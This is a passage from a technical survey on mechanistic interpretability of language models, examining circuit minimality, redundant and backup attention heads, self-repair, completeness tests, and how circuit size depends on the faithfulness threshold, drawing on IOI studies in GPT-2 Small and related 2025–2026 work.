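A faithful circuit must include a, b, and at least one component from each of the ten pairs {c, d1} to {c, d10}. Including c is enough for all ten pairs, but a circuit without c needs every d. The only subset-minimal circuits are therefore {a, b, c}, with 3 components, and {a, b, d1 to d10}, with 12. Strevens's eliminative procedure could leave either one, but only {a, b, c} is cardinally minimal.

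As before, the order of deletion decides which circuit the greedy algorithm finds. It ends with the longer circuit only if it tries deleting c before any of the ten d's, which happens one time in eleven if the order is random.

Researchers who delete the weakest components first will always get {a, b, c}. This is a reasonable way to look for a small circuit, but the norm of minimality doesn't require it. That norm excludes components that are not needed for the explanandum, and the 12-component circuit has none, since it fails if any one of its d's is removed. To exclude the weak components, we also have to prefer circuits with fewer components. Even this preference no longer favours {a, b, c} if we group the ten d's into one component, D, because {a, b, c} and {a, b, D} then both have three components and are both cardinally minimal.

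### When different circuits are the same mechanism

Trained networks also have multiple circuits that compute the same function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations, which assigned different logic gates to its neurons.

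Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a unique answer either. This method tests an algorithm by changing one of its intermediate values, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agree. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

Méloux and colleagues held both the behaviour and the method of simplification fixed, so Kohár's explanation, that two teams with different circuits may have answered different questions, does not apply here. They consider the pragmatic response that any explanation is acceptable if it supports prediction and control. People who think understanding requires a single explanation would need stricter criteria.

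Multiple circuits seem less troubling than multiple algorithms. A network can contain several sets of components that are each sufficient, so it would be a mistake to call one of them *the* mechanism. Two algorithms for the same neurons are harder to reconcile, because they are different accounts of what those neurons compute.

Some evidence suggests that language models have rival circuits as well. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a search method to find many minimal circuits instead of one. They divided the language model Qwen3-1.7B into 476 components and applied the method as the model answered multiple-choice questions. For one school subject, the method found 14 circuits, which together used 189 components and had only 7 in common. It found 10 circuits with 15 components in common for a second subject, and 8 circuits with 10 in common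 for a third.

Tsui and colleagues checked only single removals, though, and their faithfulness test is not monotonic. The circuits are therefore locally minimal, but some may contain smaller faithful ones. The search required each circuit to close at least 80% of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full one, but on new questions the circuits closed only about 38% on average.

How different two circuits look is a poor guide to whether they work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model reads a list of unrelated words, sees the first five again, and must produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control. Running each condition three times on five Pythia models, a set of open language models of increasing size, gave them 75 circuits.

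In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the edges that appeared in either. It would be easy to conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, and three further tests also counted against that conclusion:

- Transfer: edges that the search selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band.
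- Shared core: a circuit made only of edges selected in at least three of the five conditions was almost as accurate as the full circuit, except in the smallest model.
- Interchange: when the researchers replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another band, the answer followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model. Replacements from the same band did no better.

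To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to answer by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule.

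The edges that varied between bands were mostly marginal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by a separate measure of importance, those selected in every condition were well above the cut-off, while those selected in only one tended to be at or below it. Yet in the largest model, adding one band's specific edges to those common to all conditions raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. So accuracy depended on including some of these marginal edges, but little on which ones, much as any five of the toy network's d's will bring its margin to 9.5.

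They recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes accidents of search order, but it can also remove weak components that matter as a group. In the toy network, ten out of eleven random-order searches would keep c and delete all ten d's, so a majority vote would produce {a, b, c}, even though the d's together contribute as much as c.

We can't tell from the toy network's description whether its two minimal circuits are one mechanism. We would have to know whether c and the d's can replace each other on other prompts. Even for the Pythia models, the evidence covers only two tasks and one family of models, and the circuits do not distinguish between positions in the text or between features inside a component. We also can't tell from this evidence whether the models contain several independent pathways or the search picks different edges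 from a single pathway.

### Changing the network to get a smaller circuit

All of these methods take the network as they find it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, instead retrains a model so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges. The original weights stay fixed, and all the training happens in an adapter, a small set of added weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
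2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train the adapter until the reduced circuit's outputs match the original model's as closely as possible.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and the model's prediction of other text gets no more than 5% worse. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours, including IOI, on eight models. In 30 of 32 cases, the condensed circuits had fewer edges than those found by the best method for unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Most of this reduction came from the retraining. Without it, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average.

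Nineteen of the 96 runs ended with circuits of 13 edges or fewer, which were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of each. Eleven of these circuits were subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller part of them was faithful. In the worst of the other eight, the procedure had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. The eleven may not be cardinally minimal, because the tests covered only edges that the procedure had kept, and a smaller faithful circuit could exist elsewhere in the model.

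For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit has 24 attention heads, compared with 61 in a circuit of similar accuracy from the unmodified model. Seventeen of the 24 are among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, so most of the condensed circuit has a known role. But the larger circuit covers the published mechanism more completely, since it omits only one of the 26 heads while the condensed circuit omits nine.

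Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train models to be sparse from the start. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This makes a model less likely to spread a computation over many components. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

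One circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Even in these models, the automatic search kept a few nodes with negligible effect, which Gao and colleagues deleted by hand. In another circuit, they merged apparently redundant nodes into one. They warn that this merging, which is abstraction rather than elimination, can hide real differences between nodes.

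A circuit in a model trained this way explains that model, so there is no original to compare it with. However, such models are very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable ones. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two, but describe the results as preliminary. They also found that a sparse model got the nesting depth of long lists wrong because it averages over all the preceding text. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method, though one shared error is weak evidence for this.

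### Whether the smaller circuit explains the original model

Condensation starts from a model that people already use, so it matters whether the smaller circuit explains that model or only the retrained one. Senthil Kumar offers several kinds of evidence that it tells us about the original:

- On new examples, the condensed circuit typically gives the same answer as the original model 96.5% of the time.
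- Its edges were already important. A circuit found in the unmodified model typically contains all of them, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size.
- It predicts which examples the original model will get wrong better than an equally small circuit from the unmodified model does, in 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible.

This is good evidence that the original network relies on the edges condensation keeps, but much weaker evidence that it does not rely on the others. Suppose we retrained the toy network so that c contributed 2 nats and the d's nothing. The margin would still be 10, but a, b and c would now produce all of it. The new circuit would match the original's output exactly and use its three strongest components, even though those components contribute only 9 nats in the original and the d's supply the rest. Comparing errors would reveal the change only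 if c and the d's behaved differently on other prompts.

One of the experiments suggests that something like this happens in GPT-2 Small. In Wang and colleagues' proposed algorithm for IOI, some heads carry information about which name to avoid. Replacing that information with its value from another prompt should reverse the model's answer. When Senthil Kumar intervened on the same edges in both networks, the answer reversed in 93% of pairs for the condensed circuit but in only 64.5% for the unmodified model. The retrained network therefore follows the published algorithm more closely than the model the algorithm was meant to explain, perhaps because the original model also carries the information by other routes.

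Senthil Kumar accepts that the circuit describes the adapted model and may not match the original exactly. The comparison with the search without retraining supports this. If the original had already relied on so few edges, that search should have come closer to finding them. It may have missed some small circuits, but much of the difference more likely arose because retraining shifted computation from many weak edges to a few strong ones. In that case, the condensed circuit shows that the model can perform the task with very few edges after a little training, but not how much the weak edges contributed before.

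## What it means for a circuit to be complete: redundant and backup components

A minimal circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly and still leave out components that would take over if part of the circuit failed. Whether this makes the circuit incomplete depends on what "complete" means. Some researchers call a circuit complete if it keeps behaving like the full model when they ablate the same components in both. Others call it complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. Kaplan and Craver instead ask for all the relevant detail.

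### The IOI circuit and its three tests

Wang and colleagues encountered the problem while studying how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. In their account, the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Three main groups of attention heads carry out these steps.

- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
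- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Other heads help to detect the repetition, and two "negative name movers" push against the correct answer.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to write "Mary" to the output. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two copied "John".

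A circuit without the backups could therefore be faithful and still misrepresent how the model responds to damage. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to detect this. Let s(C) be the average logit difference when only the components in C work normally, let M be the full model, and let C∖K be C without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |s(M) − s(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |s(C∖K) − s(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in C.
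- Minimality: for every component v in C, there should be some set K of the circuit's other components for which |s(C∖(K∪{v})) − s(C∖K)| is large.

(The main text of the paper misprints the minimality formula. This version comes from a figure caption and fits the paper's worked example.)

The 26-head circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild" reached 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, falling short by 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, although the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did less well on the completeness test, which removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and the model and compares their logit differences. Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, only a sample could be tested. The gap between circuit and model was small when K was a random subset or a whole group of heads. But when K was built up one head at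 a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers missed the model's score by only 0.1, so it was better than the full circuit by faithfulness alone. Knocking out random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, because the model then did much better than the smaller circuit. The step-by-step search found equally large failures in both circuits.

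### A head that does nothing until another fails

A network with two heads is enough to show that a circuit can meet one criterion and fail another. Head A contributes 5 nats to the margin. Head B contributes nothing while A works, but contributes 4 nats if A is ablated.

| Heads working | Margin |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | 4 |
| neither | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. To test its completeness, we remove A from both the circuit and the network. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the network still has B and scores 4, so {A} fails the test by 4 nats. Adding B makes the circuit complete, since it is then the whole network.

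B passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test because, once A is gone, removing B lowers the margin from 4 to 0. But a locally minimal circuit would exclude B, because {A, B} scores 5 whether or not B is removed. The two definitions disagree about backups because Wang and colleagues' test includes a component if it would matter after other components are removed, while local minimality requires it to matter in the circuit as it stands.

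If we demand only 80% faithfulness, a margin of 4 is enough, so {B} passes too. A greedy search that tries to delete A first will therefore remove it and return {B}, a circuit whose only head does nothing in the intact network.

### Testing completeness by removing the circuit

Checking every subset is impractical, so many researchers run a single test, which is to remove the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use this test on a small language model that they trained on children's stories. At most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of its layers are active at a time, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They define completeness as

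C = (probability of "eat" without the circuit) / (probability of "eat" in the full model)

so that 0 is ideal. One circuit of 11 neurons has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a C of 0.2. Without any of those 11 neurons, the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 20%, so the circuit reproduces nearly all of the behaviour but is not its only source. The same ratio for {A}, with margins in place of probabilities, is 4/5, or 0.8.

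This test is the case of Wang and colleagues' criterion in which K is the whole circuit and an empty circuit scores about 0. When K is empty, their criterion reduces to faithfulness. A circuit can pass in both cases and still fail when K is only part of the circuit. Suppose A and B both need information from an earlier head, E. The circuit {E, A} scores 5, and removing it leaves 0, because B cannot work without E. But if we remove only A, the circuit scores 0 and the network scores 4. The removal test can therefore miss any backup that depends on the circuit for its information.

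None of these scores measures completeness in Kaplan and Craver's sense, since a circuit could pass every test and still be a sketch. However, their appeal to contrasts makes B part of the explanation. The margin is 5 rather than 0 because A and B are not both ablated, but A alone explains why it is 5 rather than 4.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains many of these failures by classifying how components combine. The output needs every input in an AND gate and any one input in an OR gate, while in an ADDER gate each input contributes part of the output.

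The gates a search finds depend on the direction of the experiment. Noising starts from a normal run and ablates components, while denoising starts from an ablated run and restores them.

| Gate | Ablate one input in a normal run | Restore one input in an ablated run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the output disappears | nothing changes |
| OR | nothing changes | the output returns |
| ADDER | the output falls by that input's share | the output rises by that input's share |

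A and B form something close to an OR gate. Ablating B in the intact network has no effect, but restoring B to a fully ablated network raises the margin from 0 to 4.

Most circuit searches use only noising, so they cannot find every edge of an OR gate. A search that deletes one edge at a time keeps a single edge from each OR gate, which is enough for faithfulness, and the order of deletion determines which edge it keeps. To pass the removal test, a circuit needs every edge of each OR gate but only one from each AND gate, since cutting one input disables an AND gate. Both tests require every edge of the ADDER gates. The smallest circuit that passes one test can therefore fail the other.

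Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 Small, on IOI and two other tasks, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run and, as the theory predicts, were about as faithful as the noising-only ones. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly connected heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups, and the AND gates connected heads with different roles.

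The labels are less reliable for weak components. They are correct only if both searches are equally strict, which Chen and colleagues assume is the case when both keep the same number of edges. An additive edge near the cut-off might pass one search and narrowly fail the other, and they would then mislabel it as AND or OR.

A component can also look unimportant when tested alone because it depends on others. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a network with 16 attention heads that recognises the sprays of particles, or jets, produced by top quarks. They built a circuit one head at a time and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of another kind. The fourth head raised the AUC from 0.905 to 0.909, and the fifth, L1H3, raised it to 0.947. But in an earlier test, where they copied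 the output of one head at a time from a normal run into a corrupted one, L1H3 scored lower than all but one of the heads in the circuit. They infer that L1H3 relays signals from other heads and is of little use without them.

This resembles an AND gate, and noising detects it, since ablating L1H3 alone has the second-largest effect of any head in the network. But Rai and Ganguly added the heads in only one order, so the jump to 0.947 shows that L1H3 helps a great deal once the other four are present, but doesn't show that it needs all four.

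Their evidence for redundancy in the same network is weaker. They report that ablating two heads in the same layer does much less damage than ablating each alone would suggest. But for all four pairs they tested, the joint damage equals the damage from ablating just one of the two. Redundancy could explain this, but so could the second ablation having overwritten the first.

### What later work changed about self-repair

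Researchers now call it self-repair when other components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation, which they named the Hydra effect, between whole layers of a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the full explanation.

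The IOI backups are active even in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers again and found that the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the margin by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups do some of the repair.

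Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfect backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the network is intact. The two can have the same activation and the same gradient, and ablating either one alone can have no effect. Any score based only on these measurements must then be the same for both.

Their solution is to measure each component twice:

growth = (effect of ablating it after removing the name movers) − (effect of ablating it with them present)

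In the two-head network, where A takes the place of the name movers, B has a growth of 4 − 0 = 4. An irrelevant component has a growth of 0. In GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by growth separates the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates with an AUC of 0.94, compared with at most 0.67 for the intact-model scores tested. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues' documented circuit had an incompleteness of 0.30, so their list of backups is probably not the best one. However, growth measures the response to only one knockout, and the method finds backups only for components that a researcher already knows to remove.

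Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what r contributes when the signal is absent. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal fades. The apparent repair is then a weakening of this opposition.

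Ablating A at half strength (λ = 0.5) can distinguish the two accounts. If B's contribution changes linearly with λ, as 4 − 4λ, then A contributes 2.5 nats and B contributes 2, for a margin of 4.5. If B turns on only when A is completely gone, the margin is 2.5. Full ablation can't distinguish the accounts because the margin is 4 in both cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at full, zero and reversed strength also predicted the half-strength results well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different process.

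*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that models compensate for removed heads in at least two ways. Backup heads contribute more, and copy suppression, in which some heads push down the word the model currently favours, weakens. In Pythia-410M, removing ten heads that retrieve the answer, one after another, strengthened the backups and lifted almost all of the suppression. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads still lifted the suppression, but the backups hardly responded. Backups may therefore depend on less direct routes through the network.

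### Billy's rock and Suzy's rock

In philosophers' standard example of a backup cause, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. This is pre-emption, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classes backup heads as an example of it. If the rocks arrive together and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. Craver's two kidneys are closer to overdetermination, since both are always at work.

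Mueller expects ablation to find the active cause in a case of pre-emption, and researchers can then remove that cause and look for the backup. This works only if the backup is imperfect. Ablating A reveals it because the backup, B, replaces only 4 of the 5 nats. If B replaced all 5, ablating A would change nothing. Ablating one component at a time can miss overdetermination for the same reason, so researchers may have to ablate components in groups. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of several causes usually add up.

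Strevens would include Suzy's throw in the explanation and leave out Billy's. His procedures do not obviously achieve this, because one could apparently delete the premise about Suzy and derive the shattering from Billy's throw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry and connects its solution to the assumption that the two throws are not neighbouring physical processes. A more direct answer is that Strevens requires a derivation to follow the causal process, which rules out Billy's throw because his rock never touched the bottle.

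In the earlier paper *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) argued that J. L. Mackie's theory of causation handles pre-emption best. For Mackie, a cause is a non-redundant part of a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the effect. Billy's throw would suffice only if the bottle were still standing when his rock arrived, and it was not. Similarly, B supplies 4 nats only if A is not working, so B does not explain the intact network's margin. A does explain it, even if the explanandum is only that the margin is at least 4, which would remain true if A were ablated.

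The mechanists' answer is less clear. B fails Craver's revised test because inhibiting it does not change the output and the prompt does not activate it. But failing the test does not exclude a part from the mechanism. Craver's ideally complete description would include B, because B affects what the network does under ablation.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right about counterweights, the comparison with Billy's rock is also misleading. Billy's rock plays no part in the shattering, whereas a counterweight responds to A's signal whenever the network runs. It only appears to have no effect because a push towards the answer cancels an equal push against it. So it would be part of the normal process, even though ablating it changes nothing.

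Redundant and backup components make single ablations hard to interpret. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that the effects of ablating individual edges generally do not add up to the effect of ablating them together. They think this is one reason why searches based on a single prompt do badly. With 1,000 edges, circuits found this way recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 Small's performance on an IOI prompt, compared with about 65% for a circuit based on many prompts.

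In the two-head network, A supplies the entire margin of 5 nats, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 1. If B could replace 4.9 of those nats instead of 4, ablating A would lower the margin by 0.1, the same as ablating d1 in the thirteen-component network, even though d1 contributes only 0.1 nats. A small effect under single ablation therefore does not show that a component is only weakly relevant. To tell A from d1, a researcher would have to restore each one alone, or ablate it again after removing the components that might replace it.

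## How circuit size grows with the accuracy demanded

In the toy network, three components are enough for 90% faithfulness, but reaching 100% takes the other ten as well. For a real model, the equivalent is a curve F(k), the faithfulness of the circuit found by a search that may keep k edges. Elimadi published such curves in September 2026 for two versions of GPT-2 Small. Which version looks simpler depends on how much faithfulness one demands.

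### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi compared a standard and a robust version of a model to find out whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits. Both versions started from OpenAI's released weights and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard version learned only to predict the next token. For the robust version, half of the training objective came from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a ten-step search has shifted slightly to increase the model's error as much as possible. Such an attack raises the standard version's prediction error by 1.64 nats and the robust version's by 0.36. Both versions get over 99% of IOI sentences right, so differing skill at the task would not simply explain a difference in circuit size.

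To find circuits, Elimadi used gradients to estimate each edge's effect on the logit difference and kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Every other edge took the value it would have had with the two names swapped. These are the results on 200 prompts for the larger sizes tested:

| Edges kept | Share of all 32,491 | F, standard | F, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
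| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The size of "the circuit" is then the first size at which F reaches the chosen threshold.

| Faithfulness demanded | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, standard | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
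| Edges, robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard version needs sixteen times as many edges to reach 95% accuracy as to reach 85%, and the resulting circuit is about half the network. The true factor could be from about 8 to 31, because the exact size at which the circuit reaches each accuracy level lies between two tested sizes. The robust version needs only twice as many edges for the same increase in accuracy.

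At 70%, the standard version looks simpler. The two tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust version looks much simpler at 90% and 95%. Elimadi counts anything below 85% as a partial subgraph, not a circuit, and so concludes that the robust version never needs the larger circuit. That conclusion would not hold if the cutoff were 70%.

The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed the same checks, and in a pair trained on different text. In that pair, the standard version needed 8,000 edges for 95% instead of 16,000. Elimadi trained only one standard model on each body of text and tested one set of prompts, so it is hard to say how much the numbers would vary.

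In the standard version, going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges raises F by 4 points, and the next 8,000 edges, which all have lower scores, raise it by 7. The toy network's curve cannot steepen like this, because its effects simply add up and the strongest components are added first, so each addition contributes no more than the one before. The weak edges therefore do not behave like the toy network's d's. Some may work only in combination, some may cancel each other, and the gradient estimates may have ranked some of them wrongly. Ranking by absolute score also includes edges that push against the correct name, which is probably why F is negative for both versions in circuits of 64 edges or fewer.

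Elimadi also compared the two versions using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. On the IOI prompts, 1,612 features are active in the standard version at the layer studied. Of these, 48 account for half of the total attribution (the sum of the estimated effects, ignoring sign), 193 for 80%, and 343 for 90%. The other 1,269 account for the remaining 10%, an average of less than 0.01% each.

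The robust version has 1,196 active features and needs 43, 163 and 276 of them to reach the same shares of attribution. It looks simpler at every threshold by this measure, but not when edges are counted. However, attribution shares count effects that would cancel out as if they added up, so they don't measure shares of behaviour.

### Where researchers stop

Many researchers report one circuit rather than the whole curve. They generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target of at least 80% faithfulness, according to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) uses this rule to study predictions about gender. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that accept both speech and text, where it selects 20% of the components of Qwen2-Audio and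 10% of those of Ultravox, a similar model.

The 80% rule leaves out up to a fifth of the behaviour, regardless of what produces it. In the toy network, it stops at a and b, so it drops c along with the d's. This may not matter to someone who only wants the main route from input to output, but it is risky when comparing models. At 80%, Qwen2-Audio's circuit takes up twice as large a share of its model as Ultravox's does, and Elimadi's curves show that such a ranking can reverse at another threshold.

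The accuracy demanded also affects comparisons between tasks. Veloso and Schütze found that circuits for factual gender (a sister is "she") overlap heavily with circuits for stereotypes (a nurse is "she"), and that each can perform much of the other's task. This is good evidence that the two tasks share their strongest edges. But if weak edges help the model distinguish facts from stereotypes, the 80% rule probably removed them.

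Rai and colleagues fix the size instead, keeping the top 5% of edges for every task. This makes overlaps easier to compare, because no circuit overlaps more just by being larger. Fixing the size also means assuming that every behaviour involves about the same number of edges worth including. In GPT-2 Small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, which falls between two of Elimadi's sizes. Between those sizes, F rises from 0.87 to 0.89 for the standard version and from 0.91 to 0.97 for the robust version, so the same cut-off leaves out more of the standard version's behaviour.

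A fixed budget can also be large enough for two mechanisms at once. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found using addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found using boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Seventy percent of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in only one of these two separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit's edges all belong to the same mechanism.

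In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) study a model's behaviour on single prompts. They replace some of the model's neurons with learned features and draw an attribution graph, in which each edge gives one feature's direct contribution to another or to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges with the most direct and indirect influence on the output. Their default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20%. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a software package for making such graphs, by default keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of cumulative influence and enough edges to account for 98%.

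A threshold on cumulative influence adapts to the network better than a fixed share of features does. It keeps few features when a few dominate, and hundreds when the influence is spread over a thousand weak ones. The pruned graph is often still unreadable, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand. They then change these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. This is a useful check on the features they kept, but it doesn't test whether the pruned ones were unimportant.

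Mueller and colleagues avoid a threshold altogether in the MIB benchmark, because they want to compare search methods and do not want the result to depend on one arbitrary size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results into two scores, where k is now the share of edges kept:

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. It is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so a lower score is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Arora and colleagues used CMD in January 2026 to compare ways of scoring edges and neurons.

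CMD penalises a circuit for omitting weak components, including those that push against the answer. But it gives more weight to large circuits, because those with more than 20% of the edges make up 80% of the range of sizes, while those with less than 1% make up only 1%. Most published circuits are at the small end of this range.

The choice of scale determines whether the robust or the standard version scores higher on Elimadi's curves, just as the threshold did. Measured as in MIB, the area under the curve is about 0.96 for the robust version and about 0.94 for the standard version. Elimadi used a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling in size the same weight, and on that scale the standard version scores higher, 0.87 to 0.60 (out of a possible 10.4). Neither score selects a circuit, so neither can determine which weak components to include.

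A circuit's measured size depends on the units used to count it. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that many neurons inside components that coarser methods identify as important are irrelevant. MIB accounts for this by counting a single neuron as a small fraction of the edges leaving its component. By that count, a circuit can become much smaller without losing any component entirely.

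### What changes with the ablation, the score and the data

The choice of ablation affects which edges look weak. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Mueller and colleagues ran the same gradient-based search with three kinds of replacement value for the ablated edges. The circuits had a CMD of 0.03 when the values came from an altered prompt, 0.29 when they were averages, and 0.30 when they were constants chosen to disrupt the model as little as possible. All the final tests used values from altered prompts, which gave the first search an advantage, but the gap is still large for a change in replacement values alone.

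The altered prompt also helps to define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than producing the right name. An edge that makes all names more likely would matter for producing a name but not for choosing between two.

The choice of score can change the curve just as much. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) compares a circuit's whole next-token distribution with the model's using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the toy network, with A and B as the only possible answers, ablating everything gives a distance of 0.5. Restoring a alone reduces it to 0.007, and adding b reduces it to 0.0003. By this measure a closes almost 99% of the gap and the other twelve components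 look weak, although a closes only 50% of the gap in logit difference.

The circuit found also depends on the choice of prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts came from several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. Rai and colleagues found similar differences within tasks. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant.

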